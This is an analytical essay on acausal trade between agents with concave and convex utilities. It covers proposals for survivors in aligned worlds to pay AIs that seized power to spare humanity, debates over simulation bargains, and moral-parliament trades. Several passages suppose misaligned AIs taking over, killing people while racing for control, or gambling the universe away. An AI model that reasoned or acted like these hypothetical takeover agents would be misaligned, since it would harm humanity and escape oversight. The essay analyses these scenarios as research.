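The post requires both parties to have concave utilities, which is more than the trade needs. A paperclip AI with a linear utility has 0.90 both before and after the trade, so it would accept for a slightly larger share. Similarly, in ordinary insurance, a company that is nearly risk-neutral about any single claim takes on the risk of a risk-averse customer. If both parties have linear utilities, neither can gain. According to the post, a partner with a convex utility will refuse.

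The post supports the claim that human utility is concave by assuming that its readers would prefer a certainty that half the universe becomes utopia to an even chance that all of it does. Nate Soares, co-author of the paper on functional decision theory, guessed the opposite, that one big universe might be more than twice as good as two small ones, because people enjoy themselves more together than apart. On that view, survivors should keep everything they have. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, answers that many people would clearly give up a few planets to save an Earth elsewhere, and that they could give these from their own share without the consent of those who disagree.

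The trade also assumes that neither party minds the other's goods. Humans do not object to paperclips, except for the resources they use up. Even if humans disliked each paperclip by the same amount, nothing would change, because the weighted total of paperclips also stays the same. But keeping a bargain with an AI that wanted sentient beings to suffer would mean causing suffering in the humans' own world. The post assumes that such AIs have less weight than aligned ones. Matolcsi suggests offering substitutes where possible. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting might get thirty planets instead of ten if it agreed to hunt robot foxes with no feelings.

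Each AI must also be able to predict the other and have a decision theory that lets it act on the prediction. The post relies on source code for this and expects evidential cooperation to weaken as the parties become less alike, which would be a serious problem for AIs this different. Several readers doubted that an AI built in haste would have a suitable decision theory. One pointed out that a causal decision theorist would not turn itself into a functional one, even if it could rewrite its own code. The reply conceded this but predicted that AIs would pick up better habits from human examples, such as voting. Another reader feared that more sophisticated AIs would exploit less sophisticated ones by committing first. The post's author puts only about 50% credence in its argument.

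### Who pays for one planet

The last assumption is that the aligned worlds have enough weight to offer something worthwhile in return. In 2022, Soares argued that no decision theory makes a victorious AI generous. Such an agent cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants, so somebody has to offer it something in return. He considered schemes in which humans bargain with the AI directly, threaten copies of it, or reward it with resources it gave them, and found that they all fail.

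Matolcsi largely agrees about those schemes but thinks Soares overlooked a better one, in which the payment comes from worlds where alignment succeeded. In those worlds, humanity's descendants simulate many civilisations on the verge of building powerful AI. If an AI takes over in one of these simulations but spares the humans and binds itself never to harm them, the descendants give it ten real planets. An AI that takes over without doing this gets at best a server to run on.

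An AI that takes over in our world can't tell whether it is in such a simulation. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. Even an AI with linear utility should therefore spare Earth if it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above 1 in 11.

Soares and others replied that the simulations add nothing to the argument, because an AI that cares about the whole universe will consider the total number of planets on offer, however many copies of it receive them. One commenter added that a victorious AI could run its own simulations in which its younger self conquers and keeps everything, and could easily devote more resources to them than humans devote to theirs. Matolcsi conceded that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that maximises expected utility, but kept them in the proposal in case the first AI to take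 over reasons in some other way.

Without the simulations, the trade is still insurance, but for one planet instead of a tenth of the universe. Let p be the weight of the worlds where humanity succeeded and 1 − p the weight of those where it failed. A linear AI breaks even if the survivors give it (1 − p)/p planets for each planet spared. At p = 0.1 that is nine planets, so ten would leave the AI slightly better off. Matolcsi chose ten only as an illustration, and says the number should depend on how likely success was.

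The survivors' weighted total falls, since they give up 0.1 × 10 = 1 planet and save only 0.9. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian. But someone with a strongly concave world-by-world utility loses very little by giving up ten planets out of a whole universe, and gains a great deal from a living Earth in a world that would otherwise have none.

The AI may lose more from delay than from giving up the planet. Working around the humans could delay its expansion into space, and every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Allowing for rival alien civilisations, Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable resources from a year's delay. At p = 0.1, the survivors would have to give up nine times that fraction, about one part in eleven million. He thinks that people who care about their families would readily commit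 one part in ten million.

In the same discussion, a commenter compared the situation to dividing a pie. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight over it, Bob can expect only a share about equal to his chance of winning, and simulations won't enlarge it. Ryan Greenblatt replied that even a very small share can be enough, because about one hundred-millionth of expected resources should keep humans from being killed. This seems to me the strongest point in the proposal's favour, but it applies only after the AI has secured its position. Matolcsi accepts that an AI racing to take over might kill a great many people first, because it values a better chance at the whole universe far more than a few planets.

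### How rare the survivors are

Soares doubts that the survivors have enough to offer. A 20% chance that humanity succeeds does not imply that it succeeds in 20% of branches, because the same underlying facts may doom nearly all of them. If success required 75 independent quantum coin flips to come out right, the surviving branches would have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. Survivors who gave up everything they owned could then barely buy one star from a linear AI.

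Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered that anyone who works to make AI safer must think the odds are better than 2⁻⁷⁵. Quantum accidents decades ago determined whether a particular researcher would be born. If one researcher's absence would raise the chance of disaster by even one in ten billion, a few such accidents can change the outcome with a probability far above 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares replied that he had meant the figure as the point at which a trade could no longer secure a star, not as an estimate for branches splitting off today, though his best guess was still that saving those would take more than 75 flips.

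Odds of survival that are not astronomically small can still be far too low for the trade to work. If delay loses one hundred-millionth of a universe, survivors with a weight of one in a million would have to give up about 1% of their universe. At one in a billion, they would need ten universes. Greenblatt himself says that one surviving branch in ten billion would make trade difficult.

The survivors might include other species. Greenblatt guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and thinks that even one-thousandth might be enough to prevent the worst slaughter. Soares calls this an insurance pool with high premiums, because its members tend to fail for the same reasons. He also expects competition from other AIs, which might offer two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. Matolcsi thinks that humans could outbid them, because an AI with linear utility would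 not give up several planets for one, while many humans would to save Earth.

Soares also objected that survivors could not know which of countless possible goals the AI in a lost branch had. Matolcsi answers that they could study the range of AIs that humans might have built and devote resources to each goal in proportion to how often it arises. Variety may even increase the potential gains. If the 90% were split equally among nine kinds of AI, and all ten parties shared every world equally, each party's expected utility would rise from 0.10 to 0.32 on the square-root curve. But each would also have to understand and serve nine foreign goals instead of one.

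Soares also thought that survivors would struggle to tell civilisations that had perished from plausible ones that never existed. He withdrew that objection after a private exchange with Matolcsi, and granted that the share of aliens who would help out of obligation is not vanishingly small. He still expects that aliens buying human minds for their own reasons would have more influence on what happens to us.

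Matolcsi later proposed building the coalition outwards from nearby branches. The first deal would be among the winners, human and AI, in the quantum branches that have split off since ChatGPT's release. After agreeing on terms, they could bring in branches that split off earlier, and eventually worlds that differ from ours in more than quantum accidents. Starting nearby makes it easier to agree on who belongs to the coalition and to work out what its members want. But the branches closest to ours are also the most likely to have failed if ours did, and those that split off long ago have many more lost civilisations to rescue.

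## When variance-seeking agents refuse to trade, and when they accept

Agents with concave utilities gain from spreading their resources across worlds. An agent with a convex utility prefers to concentrate them, and *Even if we lose, we win* concludes that such an AI "will not want to cooperate acausally at all". If the AI's expected resources are fixed, it wants as much variance as possible. Variance is highest when the AI gets either the whole universe or nothing, and it already faces that gamble.

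### All or nothing

The conclusion is right for the post's intended case, although an agent with convex utility does not exactly maximise variance. An even chance of 0 or 56 units and a 10% chance of 100 units (otherwise 20) both yield 28 units on average, and the even chance has the larger variance (784 against 576). But an agent with the utility x³ prefers the 10% chance of 100, because its expected utility is 107,200 rather than 87,808.

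A proof that covers every convex curve starts with a single world. Let R be the most a world can hold, and let x be what the agent holds there. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so

u(x) ≤ (x/R) u(R) + (1 − x/R) u(0).

The right-hand side is what the agent would get by exchanging x for a chance x/R of the whole world, which leaves its expected resources unchanged. Now take the weighted average over all worlds, and write μ for the expected resources Σ m_w x_w:

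Σ m_w u(x_w) ≤ (μ/R) u(R) + (1 − μ/R) u(0).

The agent reaches this upper limit by holding everything in worlds with a combined weight of μ/R and nothing in the others. If its curve is strictly convex, any other distribution with the same μ is worse. *Revisiting Gruss's inequality* (2010) credits the general bound to Edmundson and Madansky, and it is named after them.

The paperclip AI that conquers 90% of worlds already has the most variance possible for its average share. If its utility is x², where x is the fraction of a world it controls, its expected utility is 0.90. Splitting every world so that it gets 90% and the aligned AI gets 10% would reduce this to 0.9² = 0.81, so it refuses.

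An agent that starts from some other distribution may gain a lot from trade. Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI, both with the utility x², each control half of every world. With two equally weighted worlds of 100 units, each AI has a utility of 2,500. If they cooperated to make their holdings less even, with the paperclip AI taking all of one world and the staple AI all of the other, each would have 5,000. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* tells a related story about two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, in which the convex friend gives when both are poor and receives when both are rich.

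The proof also doesn't apply to trades that raise expected resources. The series *Acausal trade* describes an ideal case in which one agent likes staples, another likes green objects, and both make green staples. If making staples green takes no extra resources, a staple AI that owns one of two equal worlds gives up no staples and gains a second world full of them. Its utility under x² doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. A convex utility function therefore doesn't prevent trade when the two parties' goals don't compete for the same resources.

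### One deal under two definitions

*All About Concave and Convex Agents* objects to a different assumption, that the convex AI's utility covers only its own universe. If its utility instead counted its counterparts' resources together with its own, it could gain from trade.

In this example, two worlds each have weight ½ and 100 units of resources. A concave party with the world-by-world utility √x owns world 1, and a convex party owns world 2. They consider a deal in which the concave party gives up 36 units of world 1 and receives 16 units of world 2. The concave party would then hold 64 units of world 1 and 16 of world 2, and the convex party would hold 36 and 84. The table also includes a deal in which the convex party gives only 5 units for the 36.

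| Party and utility | No deal | 36 for 16 | 36 for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave, world-by-world √x | 5 | 6 | 5.12 |
| Convex, world-by-world x² | 5,000 | 4,176 | 5,160 |
| Convex, pooled square | 2,500 | 3,600 | 4,290 |
| Convex, world-by-world 2^x | about 2⁹⁹ | about 2⁸³ | about 2⁹⁴ |

Under the deal of 36 for 16, the convex party's expected resources rise from 50 to 60. With the world-by-world square, it still refuses, because the 16 units it would give up are the most valuable it has, while the 36 it would receive are worth the least, since they come in a world where it has nothing. It accepts with the pooled square, because only the total matters.

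The pooled party behaves like a risk-neutral insurer. The concave party gives it 36 units in the world where the concave party is rich and receives 16 in the world where it would otherwise have nothing. Since the worlds have equal weight, a fair exchange would be 16 units for 16. The other 20 are the insurer's margin, which adds 10 units to its weighted total. The concave party would still gain if it gave anything less than 64 for the same cover. An ordinary insurance company gets close to risk neutrality by holding many small, independent risks, but the pooled party is risk-neutral even with one customer because its utility function adds the two worlds together.

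So the objection succeeds, but a pooled agent with a square-root utility function would accept the same deal, so calling the pooled agent a convex agent that trades is a little misleading.

The change of definition also doesn't fit every convex agent. The post's example is a misaligned AI that has seized control of its reward, where each new bit of memory doubles the largest reward it can register. This AI wants a larger number in its own memory, so the pooled formula doesn't describe its preferences unless the AI also values the numbers its counterparts register.

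If both parties pool, they are in the same position as the queen and king with their steel. The concave party would refuse the deal of 36 for 16 because its weighted total would fall from 50 to 40. But if every unit given up produced two for the partner, each party could give up 10 units and receive 20.

### A price that even a convex agent accepts

The deal of 36 for 5 benefits both parties even if the convex party uses the world-by-world square. For 36 units of world 1, the concave party needs more than 4 units of world 2, and the convex party will give up to about 6.7. The variance-seeking agent will therefore insure the other party, but only in exchange for far more than it gives up. Under the pooled square, it would give anything below 36. The claim that it won't cooperate at all is true only of deals that leave its expected resources unchanged or raise them too little.

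The convex party will accept an equal split across worlds if it gets enough extra resources. Suppose the concave party ends with 26 units in each world and the convex party with 74 in each. The concave party's utility rises from 5 to 5.10, and the convex party's from 5,000 to 5,476. The convex party would prefer an uneven spread, but the 24 extra units of expected resources more than compensate.

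A convex agent cares about the size of a deal as well as the rate. It refuses to give up 16 units for 36, a rate of 2.25 units received for each one given up. At the same rate, it could get all of world 1 for about 44 units, which would raise its utility to about 6,540. The concave party would refuse that deal, because it would have nothing left in world 1 and a utility of only 3.33.

*Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies this difficulty for people who share a risk within one economy. It shows that an efficient division between risk-averse and risk-seeking people can take several forms. Depending on how much weight the division gives each side, the risk seekers may get everything in some circumstances and nothing in others, or they may get a fixed share. In one example, the total is always 2, the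 risk-averse side gets 1.5 and the risk seekers get 0.5. A market with fixed prices can't produce that outcome, because a risk seeker would keep buying in some circumstances and selling in others until they had everything or nothing. This suggests that a convex agent and a concave one would have to agree on a whole package, since an exchange rate alone would not lead them to one.

Steeper utility curves leave less room for trade. A convex party with utility x³ would lose from the deal of 36 for 5, and no other exchange of fixed amounts would suit both sides. If its utility were 2^x, the deal would divide that utility by 32. Giving up even one unit in its own world would halve its utility, and it would need more than 99 of the 100 units in the other world to make up for the loss. It and the concave party would therefore never agree on an exchange of fixed amounts of any noticeable size.

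### Lotteries between convex agents

Agents with convex utility functions who share a world can all gain by gambling with each other. In an example from Lauzier and colleagues, several risk seekers own equal shares of a fixed sum. No reshuffling of fixed shares would benefit all of them, but if they roll a fair die and the winner takes everything, each has higher expected utility. Two agents who hold 50 units each and have the utility function x² would each go from a utility of 2,500 to an expected utility of 5,000.

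The general method works for any starting shares. The agents divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments as long as each agent's fraction of the total, draw a random number from the interval, and give everything to the agent whose segment contains it. An agent with 30% of the resources has a 30% chance of winning, so its expected holding stays the same but its risk increases. Lauzier and colleagues prove that among strictly risk-seeking agents, a division is efficient only if each outcome gives everything to one agent. Commenters on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* had already suggested that exponential agents could flip a coin biased by their relative power, with the winner taking all. Before that, the agents might trade as usual, each doing what it does best, to increase the stakes for what one comment calls "the final trade".

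This requires a limit on debt, because without one the agents would keep raising the stakes and never reach a best arrangement. The economist Alfred Marshall dismissed risk seekers in 1890 as liable to "a restless, feverish character, unsuited for steady work". Lauzier and colleagues think their theorems partly vindicate him, and cite the trader Nick Leeson, who in 1995 kept gambling to recover his losses until Barings Bank collapsed.

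Two convex agents that each own a whole world have nothing to gain by gambling, because each already has everything in one world and nothing in the other, as if a coin flip had decided between them. If the worlds are the same size, any lottery that helped one agent would harm the other. This is the strict form of the refusal to trade in *Even if we lose, we win*, and it still holds when lotteries are allowed.

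A concave party can, however, trade with a convex one by offering a lottery. In the earlier example, the agent with utility 2^x refused every exchange of fixed amounts, but it would accept the following deal. It gives up 0.01 units in world 2, and in return the concave party hands over all 100 units in world 1 with a probability of 0.8%. Giving up the 0.01 units lowers the convex agent's utility by about 0.7%, while the chance of another 100 units raises it by 0.8%. The concave party's utility also rises, from 5 to 5.01, because even 0.01 units is valuable in a world where it would otherwise have nothing. A fixed transfer of 0.8 units in world 1 would have the same expected size, but it would add less than 1 to the convex agent's utility of about 10³⁰.

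### The last house on Earth

*All About Concave and Convex Agents* uses a story to show how dangerous it could be to live beside a variance-seeking agent. An AI whose utility doubles with every added unit of resources has hollowed out the Earth and expanded into space. One human remains, in a townhouse, with a bomb that would set off a chain reaction destroying the accessible universe. The threat has kept the AI away. Taking the house would add only a tiny fraction to the AI's resources, and its best plan of attack has a one in eighty billion chance of success, with the bomb going off if it fails.

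The AI attacks, and the universe is lost. By its own utility function, it chose correctly. A one in eighty billion chance is worth taking if success multiplies utility by more than eighty billion, and an exponential agent whose utility doubles with each unit gets that from 37 extra units. In the story, the gain from the house is 300 billion doublings. Deterrence relies on the other side having something it would hate to lose, but this agent considers everything it has trivial compared with a small gain.

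One commenter replied that the human should have offered a lottery. With probability one in seven billion, the human surrenders the house. Otherwise, the AI gives back the world and switches itself off. The AI accepts because these odds are better than those of its attack, and the human almost certainly recovers everything. The commenter concluded that perhaps the holdout was the one being unreasonable. Humans facing such an AI might similarly offer it a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of an unopposed takeover. The AI would prefer that chance to a fight that destroyed a single kilogram of its resources.

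The trade is hard to enforce because, as with Alice and Bob's coin, the loser gains nothing by honoring it once the number is drawn. The human must therefore be able to predict that the AI will keep its word. The AI must also be unable to find better odds by cheating. An offer that beats the AI's best plan today may be worse than a plan it thinks of later.

According to the comment, concave AIs would not necessarily be safer neighbours. A risk-averse AI might decide that killing all humans now is more reliable than leaving them free to build such a bomb later, because it has much more to lose from a small chance of disaster than it could gain from a little extra land.

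### Whether convex agents would last

The discussion under *All About Concave and Convex Agents* raised the possibility that nobody will ever meet a powerful convex agent, because such agents gamble until they are ruined. An agent that bets everything double or nothing on twenty fair coin tosses in a row keeps anything in fewer than one world in a million. In those worlds it has about a million times what it began with, so its weighted total across worlds is unchanged. A concave partner would still find it a poor insurer, since it could pay out only in those worlds.

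A convex agent might stop gambling for several reasons. Once it has everything in reach, it has no one left to gamble with. It may also think that the resources it could ever win are limited. Or its best hope may be a discovery in physics that opens up vastly more resources, in which case it should first secure enough for the research and might reasonably avoid risking them. The post acknowledges that the holdout story skips the most dangerous period, before the AI has left Earth. Because the universe is expanding, waiting puts more stars out of reach, so a convex AI would accept wild risks to launch a moment sooner, and would probably fail. According to the post, this probably doesn't make convex AIs safe to ignore. Opportunities to gain a great deal by risking one's existence may be rare, and an AI with many copies and no rivals would find it hard to risk its existence at all.

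Another commenter argued that repeated gambling would turn any rational agent into a concave one, because of the Kelly criterion. Under this rule for repeated bets, a gambler stakes the share of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If a coin wins 60% of the time at even odds, a Kelly bettor stakes 20% of their wealth on each toss, which multiplies expected wealth by about 1.5 over ten tosses. Staking everything each time multiplies it by about 6.2, but with only a 0.6% chance of avoiding ruin. Over many tosses the Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer, which is why those who remain in the game tend to look risk-averse. But a convex agent cares more about the rare enormous win than about almost certainly coming out ahead, so the Kelly criterion gives it no reason to change its bets or its utility function.

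### Whether they would arise

It is less clear whether anyone would build or breed a convex agent. The post argues that most agents in most environments should have concave utility, because they do the best projects first and further resources go to worse ones, so returns diminish. It also suggests that evolution has produced concave agents.

People are variance-seeking only in some situations. According to the studies that Lauzier and colleagues review, people are usually risk-averse about moderate and likely gains but risk-seeking about unlikely gains and most losses. This explains how the same person can buy both insurance and lottery tickets. But it is weak evidence for convex utility, because these attitudes change with the probabilities, which no single curve u can represent. Lauzier and colleagues use a theory in which people also distort the probabilities, so even someone with a concave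 curve will gamble on long odds. Such a person might want a lottery between worlds even though each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the last.

Artificial agents could acquire convex utility functions from their training. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, early improvements come easily and later ones are small. A designer might increase the reward for later improvements so that the system keeps responding to them, and the post suggests that an agent trained this way could value later resources more than earlier ones. A follow-up comment mentions a talk about an industrial optimisation process that raised rewards over time for this reason, but expresses doubt that this would lead to a convex utility function. If late solutions earned much more than early ones, the system would learn to delay. Competition is another possible source of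 convexity, because when a tiny advantage decides who survives, the last small improvement can be worth more than all the earlier ones together.

None of this is evidence about an actual AI, and the post leaves the question open. An AI's utility can also be convex in resources without being convex in what those resources produce. Many industries have increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. If paperclip production worked this way, an AI that valued every paperclip equally would have a utility function convex in steel.

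## Trades that depend on how large the world turns out to be

The trades so far were mostly between parties who were rich in different worlds. Two parties who are rich in the same worlds and poor in the same worlds can also gain from trade if they value size differently. The one whose utility is more concave takes a larger share of the small worlds, and the other takes a larger share of the large ones.

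### Amicus and Vespasian

*All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives an example of such a trade between two friends, Amicus and Vespasian. They don't yet know their place in society, but they are equally likely to have 10 gold each or 40 gold each. Amicus has the utility √x and Vespasian has x². They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus some gold if they are poor, and that Amicus will give Vespasian the same amount if they are rich. The post uses a payment of 5 gold, but 10 is better for both.

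| | No pact | 5 gold each way | 10 gold each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amicus's gold (poor / rich) | 10 / 40 | 15 / 35 | 20 / 30 |
| Vespasian's gold (poor / rich) | 10 / 40 | 5 / 45 | 0 / 50 |
| Amicus's expected utility | 4.74 | 4.89 | 4.97 |
| Vespasian's expected utility | 850 | 1,025 | 1,250 |

(The post gives 4.47 for Amicus without the pact, apparently because two digits were swapped.)

In Alice and Bob's coin game, the total was always $30, so the players could remove all risk. Amicus and Vespasian have either 20 or 80 gold between them, so at least one of them must bear some risk. The pact shifts that risk to Vespasian, who welcomes it.

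The two payments need not be equal. For 10 gold when they are poor, Amicus would pay up to 14.85 when they are rich, and Vespasian would accept as little as 1.24. Vespasian's utility function doesn't have to be convex either. If it were linear, he would be indifferent to exchanging 10 for 10, but both friends would gain if he gave 10 and received 12. The same is true if he pools his resources across the two cases, whatever the shape of his utility function. If both friends had the utility √x, no such pact could help one without hurting the other.

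### Why there is a cutoff

Suppose two parties, A and B, bargain over control of whole worlds. A values a world of size n at n^a and B values it at n^b, where a is greater than b. A party that controls half of a world gets half of that value.

Suppose A gives up some control of a small world, of size m, in return for some control of a large one, of size n. Let r be the share A receives for each unit of share it gives up, with each share weighted by the probability of its world. A gains if r is greater than (m/n)^a, and B gains if r is less than (m/n)^b. Since m/n is below 1 and a is greater than b, (m/n)^a is less than (m/n)^b, so some rate always benefits both. For example, suppose the large world is 100 times the size of the small one and equally likely. If A's utility is linear and B's follows a square-root curve, A would give up the whole small world for anything above 1% of the large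 one, and B would offer up to 10%.

The ratio of A's value to B's is n^(a−b), which rises with world size n, so both gain by swapping whenever A controls part of a smaller world and B controls part of a larger one. They can keep swapping until A controls every world above some cutoff size and B controls every world below it. The probabilities affect how much of one world is exchanged for how much of another, but A always ends up with the larger worlds.

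In the next table, a world is equally likely to have size 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. One party is linear. The other is size-blind (b = 0), meaning it cares whether it controls the world but not how large the world is.

| Division of control | Linear party | Size-blind party |
|---|---|---|
| Each has half of every world | 138.9 | 0.50 |
| Linear party gets only size 1,000 | 250 | 0.75 |
| Linear party gets sizes 100 and 1,000 | 275 | 0.50 |

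Both parties prefer the second row to the first. In the third row, the linear party gets the whole gain and the size-blind party breaks even.

The cutoff is sharp because half of a world is worth half as much as the whole. The division is more gradual if a party's curve applies instead to the amount it holds, as Amicus's does. A linear party values an extra unit equally in every world, so it and a concave party trade until the concave party does too. The concave party then holds the same amount in every world large enough to supply it and everything in smaller worlds, while the linear party gets the rest.

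These worlds may be possible sizes of a single universe or separate universes that all exist. *Universes can specialize*, a 2026 post, considers the second case. It notes that some agents might want a whole small universe used in a particular way and would gain nothing from a larger one. If a tenth of universes are far better than the rest for producing most goods, the other nine-tenths might go mostly to such agents.

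### Tom and Eve

Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, applies the idea to possible sizes of our own universe. "Astronomical waste" is the value lost if the universe's resources never support worthwhile lives. In Dai's example, Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support at least 3^^^3 computing operations or only 10^120. The first number is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s, and the second is roughly what cosmology suggested at the time.

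Tom and Eve agree that he will give her everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is small, and that she will give him $100,000 if it is large. Eve's money buys her the same things in either universe, and she gains $450,000 on average. Tom wants money to improve the odds that advanced AI leads to a good future. If a dollar improves those odds equally in either universe, and the value at stake is proportional to the universe's capacity, then Tom gains from the deal as long as the large universe has more than ten times the capacity of the small one, which it easily does.

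Few people are as single-minded as Tom or Eve. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed an imaginary "moral parliament" for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Dai realised that these delegates would make deals like Tom and Eve's. When a vast universe still seemed likely, the utilitarian delegates would have given up their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. Since our universe now appears to be small, delegates who care little about astronomical waste would be in control.

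Dai still cared about astronomical waste, but asked whether he should act as if the delegates had made the deal and stop caring. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he says a total utilitarian might follow this reasoning, but accepts that she might reject it.

### How much influence the utilitarians would sell

Whether the utilitarian delegates would have traded away all their votes in the small universe depends on the probability of each size and the terms of the trade. Suppose they have half the seats, and the other delegates value votes equally in both universes. If each size is equally likely, the others will give up all their votes in the large universe only if they get at least as many in the small one, so the utilitarians must give up all their votes there. But if the large universe has only a 1% chance, the others break even when they receive about half a percentage point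 of the votes in the small universe. The utilitarians could then hold every vote in the large universe and keep nearly all their votes in the small one.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an analysis of deals that people might make before artificial general intelligence arrives, has an example with similar terms. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a totalist moral view is correct, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each starts with 50 units in either case. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the totalist view is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it is not. Her expected utility rises from 545 to about 1,040, and his from 50 to 50.4.

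The example also shows why enormous stakes don't produce enormous gains from trade. With one equally rich partner, Ava can at most double what she has in the high-stakes case. In a large market with fair odds, she could increase it at most tenfold by giving up everything in the other case, even if resources did 10^100 times as much good. The limit is one divided by the probability of the high-stakes case. Tom faces even odds, so at fair odds he could at most double his money in the large universe. In Dai's example, he gives up everything in the small universe for only 10% more in the large one. He is still better off, but the terms strongly favor Eve.

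The two cases support different conclusions about Dai's question. Deals made when the odds were even could have left the utilitarian delegates with no influence here. Dai also asked whether delegates should make such deals from now on, since the cosmology is still uncertain. If a vast universe now seems unlikely, the utilitarians could gain influence there by giving up only a little here. They would lose most of their influence here only if the other delegates used their eagerness to demand much more in return.

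The utilitarians might also have reasons to keep their influence in a small universe. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that much richer universes might be simulating ours, so our choices could affect what happens in them. A commenter on the post added that resources here could be useful even to someone who cares only about larger universes, since she could trade them acausally for influence there. Their value to her would then depend on what agents elsewhere would offer for them.

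### Ordinary people and powerful people

Delegates could also trade influence according to how powerful a person turns out to be. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a deontological theory, on which what matters most is that she herself breaks no moral rule, and a theory on which what matters is the total good she does. Her opportunities to lie or steal are roughly the same whether or not she is powerful, but with power she can do far more good. The deontological delegates therefore count every possible position in life equally, while the others weight each position by its impact. A theory in between might weight each position by the square root of its impact.

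If impact has a log-normal distribution, in which most people have modest impact and a few have a great deal, the least influential 75% of people might account for about 38% of the total. The deontological delegates could take those 75% and leave the top 25% to the others. An equal split of influence over everyone would give each side 50% of what it cares about, while this trade would give the deontological delegates 75% and the others 62%.

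The 38% figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 in the logarithm of impact. With a standard deviation of 2, the bottom 75% would account for about 9% of total impact, and the delegates who care about impact would gain much more from the same division. Either way, ordinary people would follow moral rules, while leaders would try to maximise total welfare and pay little attention to their own wrongdoing.

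Many deontologists would reject this trade, because it treats rule-following as a quantity to maximise across the lives a person might have had. On their view, the fact that a leader would have been honest as a shopkeeper does not permit her to lie. The trade fits a theory whose goal is for as many people as possible to behave well, but not one that forbids each person to do wrong.

A bargain based on size or influence also requires a way to determine them. The delegates might agree to spend heavily on physics to learn how large the universe is, just as parties to a financial contract pay auditors.

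### Objections to acting on the deal

The most obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. Dai says that either he had no working parliament when a vast universe seemed likely, or its delegates failed to think of the trade. An updateless agent might honour the deal anyway, but Dai points out that nobody knows what updateless decision theory implies for humans.

The parliament may also be the wrong model. Dai became more doubtful about it after seeing this consequence, but he noted that a parliament without trade has problems too. In the table of four world sizes, both parties would rather give the linear party the largest world than split every world in half. A person who forbids her delegates to trade may end up with the equal split even though it is worse by every theory she takes seriously. But that argument compares the options before anyone knows the size of the world, and if the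 world turns out to be small, the linear delegates would rather have kept their half.

One reader of the post argued that if the parliament decides one action at a time, its delegates can't trade votes between decisions, so they miss gains that all of them want. But if it settles everything in advance, it must also plan for the person's moral views to change as she learns more about ethics. The reader leaned towards the second option but thought it would be messy.

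A rival approach is to rate each option by each theory, weight the ratings by the theories' probabilities, and choose the option with the highest average. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, explains that this rule is vulnerable to fanaticism, because improbable possibilities with enormous stakes can dominate the decision. If the ratings share a common scale, total utilitarianism could easily dominate even in a universe limited to 10^120 operations. The person would then have no reason to care less about astronomical waste.

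Ordinary learning would change a philanthropist's giving in the same direction as a deal like Tom's, but not by the same amount, although another reader thought the two would give the same advice. If she divides her money equally between present needs and the far future, both would have her give more to the far future if the universe turns out to be vast, and less if it turns out to be small. But even the smaller universe has a future far larger than the present, so a utilitarian who has just learned its size may still want most of the money to go to the far future, while a deal like Tom's would send none of it there.

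The same reader doubted that a person could keep both sides of the bargain. If the universe were vast, the utilitarian delegates would be entitled to great sacrifices, but people who sacrifice too much often become less productive. If the person could not deliver those sacrifices, the delegates would have no reason to give up their influence in a small universe.

### Agreements between people who can meet

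People who can meet can make an actual deal instead of relying on a hypothetical one. Forethought recommends allowing at least some agreements before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates technological progress. In one example, Annie and Bob face an even chance of having 100 units each or 10 units each. Annie's utility is linear in her units, and Bob's is the base-10 logarithm of his. They agree that Bob gives Annie 30 units if both are rich, and she gives him 8 if both are poor. Her expected utility rises from 55 to 66, and his from 1.50 to 1.55.

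They could do better still if Annie paid Bob all 10 of her units when both were poor and he paid her 36 when both were rich. Her utility would then be 68, and his would be slightly higher than under the original deal. This fits the rule for a linear party and a concave one, because Bob gets everything in the small world.

Annie and Bob agree about the odds and differ only in how much they value resources in each case. If they were trading because they disagreed about the odds, at least one of them would be mistaken, and the fact that both wanted the deal would be weaker evidence that it was good.

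Like the players in the coin game, they must agree before they learn the result. A written contract can bind them afterwards, but Forethought doubts that existing law would enforce many of these deals. Common-law courts generally don't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't yet exist, and most of the wealth created by an intelligence explosion might come from such contracts.

People may also agree to terms they don't understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and many sold them almost immediately for very little. Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that people can trade away, perhaps at 10%, and letting a later, wiser judge cancel agreements that were clearly unwise at the time. The moral parliament would need similar protection, because its delegates might make trades based on moral views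 that the person later abandons.

### Theories steeper than linear

Total utilitarians might not get the largest worlds even if everyone kept the bargain. With more than two parties, the same reasoning produces several size cutoffs. If a third party values a world of size n at n², the bargain can give it the largest worlds. Total utilitarians, who value worlds linearly in n, may then get only the middle range, while the size-blind party gets the smallest worlds. Soares's guess that one big universe might be more than twice as good as two small ones is a mild version of the third party's view.

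A comment on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests that an agent with an exponential utility function would bet on the size of the universe, giving up its share of small universes for a bigger share of large ones. This holds only if the agent applies its utility function to each world separately, because an agent that applies it to the total across a known set of worlds has no reason to outbid a total utilitarian.

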